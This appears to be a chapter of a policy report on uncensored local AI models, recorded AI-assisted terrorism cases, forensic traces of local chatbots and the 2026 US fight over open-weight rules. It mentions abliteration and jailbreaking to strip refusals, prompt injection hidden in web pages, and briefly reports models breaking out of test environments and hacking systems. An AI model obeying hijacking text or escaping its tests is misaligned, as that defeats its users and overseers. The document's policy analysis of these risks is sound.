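Tech Against Terrorism also records real incidents. By July 2026 it had listed more than 30 public cases in which AI had helped someone plan or carry out terrorism, extremist violence or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation linked them to more than 70 deaths. Its published totals do not separate local models from hosted services, so they do not show how many of these people, if any, ran a model on their own computer.

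In the best-documented deadly case, the attackers used a hosted service. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reported that a group aligned with al-Qaeda had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before the November 2025 explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi. OpenAI had access to the provider-side controls that llama.cpp lacks, but they did not prevent the attack.

GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, described three other cases involving AI from 2025. A man planned an explosion in Las Vegas in which he killed himself. A 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, used AI to draft his manifesto and prepare for a stabbing at his school. A man arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York said he had "used AI" to help make it. GNET did not attribute any of the three cases to a local model, and it warned that the effect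 of AI in each was difficult to determine. The same caution applies to the 70 deaths, because an attacker who used a chatbot might have been able to carry out the attack without it.

Newer cases are no clearer. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), a review from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, opens with a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested in August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police alleged that he might have used AI to plan it, but had released few details.

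The evidence about uncensored models in particular is much thinner. WNYC cited a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get around a model's refusals, and another user recommended an abliteration program. Both cases show interest among people who might do harm, but neither is evidence of a completed crime, and the chat-room claim could have been a boast. Some websites also offer uncensored models as a hosted service, so people who use these models don't necessarily run them locally.

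In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, several experts questioned how much difference such a model would make, since a would-be terrorist can already find bomb-making information online fairly easily. Tech Against Terrorism replied that it is wrong to assume one piece of information is decisive. In its view, a model can also correct a mistake, suggest a better target or overcome a person's doubts, and these small pushes add up over a long conversation. Hunter, who had a similar worry, described abliterated models that cheerfully praised a user's idea of building a bomb, and feared the effect on someone with no other social contact. This danger is plausible, but the pilot did not test it, because none of its conversations went beyond the first answer.

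The organisation also accepted sceptics' common observation that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and widely available technology to anything exotic. It argued that an uncensored model on a private computer fits that description very well. The description does fit a 27-billion-parameter model, but not yet the largest open models, which need far more memory than a home computer has.

### Why misuse on local machines is hard to count

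The cases that reach a public list are not a representative sample. Police can ask OpenAI for a suspect's ChatGPT records, but they must find evidence of a local model on the suspect's own computer. If they never seize the computer, or do not know what to look for, the model will not appear in the case file. Court cases also lag months or years behind the conduct they describe. Hosted chatbots would therefore dominate the list if attackers rarely used local models, but also if they used them fairly often and investigators missed it.

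The evidence left on the computer depends on the software. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) installed LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp on clean Windows and Linux systems and gave each the same ten prompts, ranging from "How to make cake?" to requests for code. Some contained unusual keywords that would be easy to search for. He then shut the systems down and compared their disks with copies made before the test.

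Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and their replies from LM Studio, along with the time of each conversation and the name of the model. Ollama had kept the prompts he typed into it but not the replies, and its history file did not include prompts sent through other programs. He recovered the llama.cpp prompts that he had included in the command that started the program, because the operating system stores such commands, but none that he typed during an interactive session.

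These differences follow from what the programs are for. LM Studio is a finished chat application whose users expect to reopen old conversations. llama.cpp is mainly an engine for other software, and leaves storing a history to that software. Even without a history, the model file usually stays on the disk, and the labels at the start of a GGUF file help an investigator identify which model someone had, but not what they asked it.

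Murtuza tested one version of each program, from August 2025, so later versions may behave differently. The tests also assumed a user who was not trying to hide anything. The results still complicate the privacy argument for local models. Running a model at home keeps a conversation from the AI company, but a program such as LM Studio leaves a full transcript for anyone who gets access to the computer. Murtuza noted that these records can reveal more than a diary, and argued that investigators should search them only within the limits of a specific warrant.

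### Weidmann's defence of uncensored models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program that automates abliteration, defended the technique in an NPR interview carried by WNYC. He compared AI to a search engine, a system for processing and retrieving information that people can use in many ways. He said that its use by criminals was "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools".

Few people would dispute that models are tools, but societies treat tools differently according to the damage they can do. The Tech Against Terrorism pilot tested the comparison with a search engine, and more than half of its models produced something that equivalent searches had not. Weidmann's argument is stronger if the added help is small, or if ordinary models already give most of it. Removing refusals from a model that already answers many harmful questions changes less than the word "uncensored" suggests.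 Sokhansanj's unmodified models complied with nearly a fifth of unsafe requests, and four of the models in the pilot ran on services that their developers controlled.

Weidmann also objects that a very small number of companies decide what their models may discuss, which he said creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He believes that if powerful people have unrestricted models and everyone else does not, this "will lock in power structures forever". Howard made a similar case for decentralization in 2023, but about access to the models themselves. Weidmann extends it to refusals, because a company's own staff can use a version of the model that does not refuse while the public gets the restricted one.

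Tech Against Terrorism expects much the same shift in power that Weidmann hopes for, but fears it. It warns that AI lets a handful of committed people do things that used to require an intelligence service, and so challenge much larger organisations, including states. Both Weidmann and Tech Against Terrorism assume that unrestricted models make small groups considerably more capable. If they do not, uncensored models are less dangerous than the critics think, but withholding them would also do less to entrench the powerful.

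Weidmann expects that websites may start to remove abliterated models. He told NPR that he was working to keep his program available to the public if Hugging Face and similar platforms do so.

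## The dispute over restricting open weights, 2026

While Weidmann prepared for websites to remove altered models, the US government sought ways to control the original models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on federal reviews of new frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Roll Call (2026) reported that the reviews were voluntary, and two members of Congress wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the reviews would last 30 days. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, the review is its last chance to find a problem while it can still act on it.

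Ten days later the government used a much stronger power against a hosted model. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide. If customers had been running downloaded copies, those would have kept working. Critics of open weights can cite this as an example of the control that is lost when weights are published, though a business that suddenly lost its AI system might see it as a good reason to run its own.

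In mid-July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model in the world, with 2.8 trillion weights. It performed nearly as well as the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation, or training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that publish such models. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered using the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have effectively barred American companies from using the models without a licence.

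By 20 July the administration was reportedly reviving the idea of banning Chinese models, but David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, publicly championed open weights. Moonshot did not publish Kimi K3's weights until 27 July, so much of the argument about restricting the model took place before anyone could download it.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely (Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led it. The signatories included Meta, Mistral, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Hugging Face, which employs the makers of llama.cpp.

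Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argued that open weights let a hospital or a small business use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task, and that customers who hold the weights cannot become locked into one provider. On safety, they conceded that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argued that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find flaws that a single company would miss. They also pointed out that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. In one example earlier that month, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment.

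The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall but poor for published weights, because the harm may only become demonstrable after release, as NTIA acknowledged in 2024.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement published by the company. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argued that this danger did not depend on whether the weights were public, and that the worst model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army.

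His secondary fear was misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Here he did think open weights might be riskier, since nobody can easily monitor their use or withdraw them. But he said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks. He proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

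The main disagreement was over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, and gave biology as his example. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The letter's argument works better for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can write and distribute a fix within days, but even there it depends on defenders getting the tools in time. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had judged the added cyber risk of open models to be low, partly because they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. A downloadable model close to the frontier makes that assumption less likely to hold.

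Both sides had money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. Microsoft can rent out servers to run open models, and Hugging Face's website depends on people publishing them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

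Anthropic, by contrast, sells access to closed models and has released no open ones. In the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) accused it of opposing a ban while wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Restrictions on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, but Amodei rejected a ban on Chinese models, the measure that would have protected Anthropic's American sales most directly. Commercial interest also does not fully explain why Anthropic stood alone. OpenAI and Google depend on closed models too, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that both signed the letter within days. Signing required little of them, because the letter did not commit anyone to publishing a model.

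### Kimi K3 does not fit on a laptop

The letter and Amodei's statement both discuss open-weight models as one category, but Kimi K3 has about a hundred times as many weights as the model Gerganov was using at home in June. The memory that the weights need shows how different the two are in practice:

| Model | 16 bits per weight | 4.5 bits (typical for home use) | 1.5 bits (the lowest llama.cpp lists) |
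|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 15 GB | 5 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 1,575 GB | 525 GB |

Gerganov's RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 GB of memory. It can hold Qwen3.6-27B at 4.5 bits per weight with room to spare, but Kimi K3 would need 50 such cards. Even at 1.5 bits, where the rounding is likely to seriously damage the model's answers, Kimi K3 would need 17.

Almost everyone who uses Kimi K3 will therefore do so through a company that serves it, or on rented or purpose-built machines. Companies that serve the model can filter requests and suspend customers, and a government can order them to. The weights cannot be recalled, and a well-funded criminal group or a foreign state could still run the model privately. But fairly few people can use it unobserved, whereas anyone with a good gaming computer can use the 27-billion-weight model that way.

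The arguments about laptop models and frontier models concern different dangers. Models run at home are the hardest to supervise but not the most capable. A rule written for Kimi K3 might not affect an uncensored Qwen model, and covering every model that fits on a laptop would also restrict thousands of harmless ones.

The two categories are still connected, because a large open model can help produce small ones. Anyone running Kimi K3 can collect its answers and use them to train a model that fits on a home computer, without asking Moonshot for access. This kind of distillation does not transfer everything the large model can do, but it is one reason small models improve.

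### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2024, NTIA hoped the delay between closed and open models would give the government time to react. That delay is now short. Amodei wrote in his July statement that distillation can bring the best Chinese models within a few months of the best American ones, and that many of the companies doing it publish their weights. Kimi K3's results fit that estimate.

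His estimate concerns the most capable models, which are far too large for a home computer. For smaller models, the closest equivalent is an August 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI, *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*. It found that models able to run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. If that delay still holds, models running on home computers will match the best models of July 2026 in the first half of 2027. The true delay may be longer, because developers sometimes tune small models to do well on benchmarks, and small models can store fewer of the obscure facts that a dangerous project might need.

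Even a year is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. A government that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model could use the months to warn hospitals or fix software, but it could hardly count on setting up a new regulator before a downloadable model had the same ability.

### Where control could still act

Some controls, such as export controls on chips, apply before a model exists. Amodei argued that China cannot make enough chips of its own, and so cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. If he is right, fewer chips would mean weaker Chinese models for anyone to download in future, but would not affect Kimi K3 or any other file already in circulation. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

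Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, the only safeguard that remains when the file is copied. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, then checked those documents with a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous text. A quantized model of this size fits on an ordinary laptop, so the experiment is relevant to local use.

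The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on texts about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this through as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few dozen steps, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best of those safeguards. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

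Filtering is a much stronger protection than a trained refusal, because abliteration cannot supply facts the model never learned. Its main weakness was that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool, and many home users now connect their models to the web. The tests also used proxy questions for weapons knowledge, not attempts to make a weapon. Filtering may be harder for cyberattacks, since the knowledge needed to break into a program overlaps heavily with that needed to write or repair one. It also prevents misuse only of models whose developers choose to filter. Amodei mentioned another possible method, modular training, which Anthropic had worked on with the research company AE Studio.

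Testing before release can keep a dangerous model off laptops if the developer has to wait for the results and the testers consider what happens once someone removes the model's refusals. It has no effect on models already released, and it also has to cover foreign developers. British and American evaluators jointly assessed Kimi K3's cyber ability, but neither country could have made its developer, a Beijing company, withhold the weights. Amodei accepted that testing would need to be global and include China, and he thought limited cooperation against biological weapons was possible because China would benefit too.

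Liability also targets the decision to publish, by making a developer pay for harm it should have prevented. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A developer that publishes weights would also have to consider altered versions. This might persuade a cautious American company to filter its data or keep a model private, but it would have little influence over a company in Beijing or an anonymous uploader. The draft also covered only the most capable models, so it would probably not apply to someone who uncensors a 27-billion-weight model.

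Once the weights are public, a hosting site such as Hugging Face can only make the model harder to find. Companies that run open models for paying customers, including Amazon, Microsoft and smaller firms such as Together AI and Fireworks, could apply most of the provider-side controls that OpenAI applies to ChatGPT. Those controls would limit how their customers use Kimi K3, but would not affect people running llama.cpp at home.

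The remaining option is to regulate the runtime itself. Neither the open letter nor Amodei's statement proposes any duty for programs such as llama.cpp, and the main bills in Congress are aimed at the developers of frontier models. Such a duty would be hard to make effective. A runtime could compare each file's digital fingerprint with a list of banned models, but changing a single weight or quantizing the model again produces a different fingerprint. Users could also remove the check, so the rule would mostly inconvenience people who had no reason to evade it.

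### The safe harbour and the SAFE AI Act

Two American proposals from autumn 2026 address opposite concerns. The conservative Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) focuses on the shortage of good American open models. It argues that developers increasingly start with Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek because American companies publish weights only occasionally and unpredictably.

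The leading American laboratories were meanwhile asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate on security threats without being prosecuted for collusion. The institute proposed that companies using the safe harbour should in return have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed independent risk evaluations.

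The institute bases its case partly on tests that found Chinese models far easier to jailbreak, or talk out of their refusals, and to hijack. Jailbreaking matters less than it seems for local use, since anyone who wants a model without refusals can download one. Hijacking is a better reason to want an alternative. An outsider's instructions, hidden in a web page for example, take over a model that is working for someone else, and the victim may be the person who installed it. The proposal would give such users more choice, but it would also release more capable weights that could never be recalled, so a great deal depends on how strict the evaluations are.

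The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would give the government more power to stop a model. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, frontier developers would have to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work. Violators would face civil penalties, and the government would have emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford add in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system of evaluations.

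Jacobs argued that no industry gets to police itself, and that AI companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Maloy said, more mildly, that developers of the most powerful systems should be able to show they have "done their homework" before the systems are widely used, with outsiders checking the work. Both stressed that states could adopt stronger protections.

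That last feature is controversial. The two members of Congress who wrote for Bloomberg Government in June had argued for a single national framework, and their draft bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Complying with many different state laws raises costs, which large developers can bear more easily than small ones. The open letter's signatories had objected more broadly to premature restrictions, which they thought would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. Kimi K3 makes the concern about innovation moving overseas hard to dismiss, because an American law could delay an American open model while users kept downloading Chinese ones.

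The government could use an emergency power to take a hosted model out of use at any time, but with open weights it would have to act before release. If a bill defines "frontier" as a fixed level of ability, it will eventually cover home-sized models as they improve, but if it defines the term as the best models of the moment, it may never cover home-sized models, however capable they become.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senate talks on a duty of care and a power to block releases had stalled by late September. Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill associated with Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thought it might make dangerous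 releases harder to prevent. Safety advocates were now accusing Anthropic of wanting too little regulation, three months after defenders of open models had made the opposite accusation.

By 4 December there were three serious bills on frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act draft, a revised FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Congress had not passed any of them. Hashim and colleagues wrote that Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, which suggests that the voluntary reviews of June had become much closer to compulsory. The White House had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.
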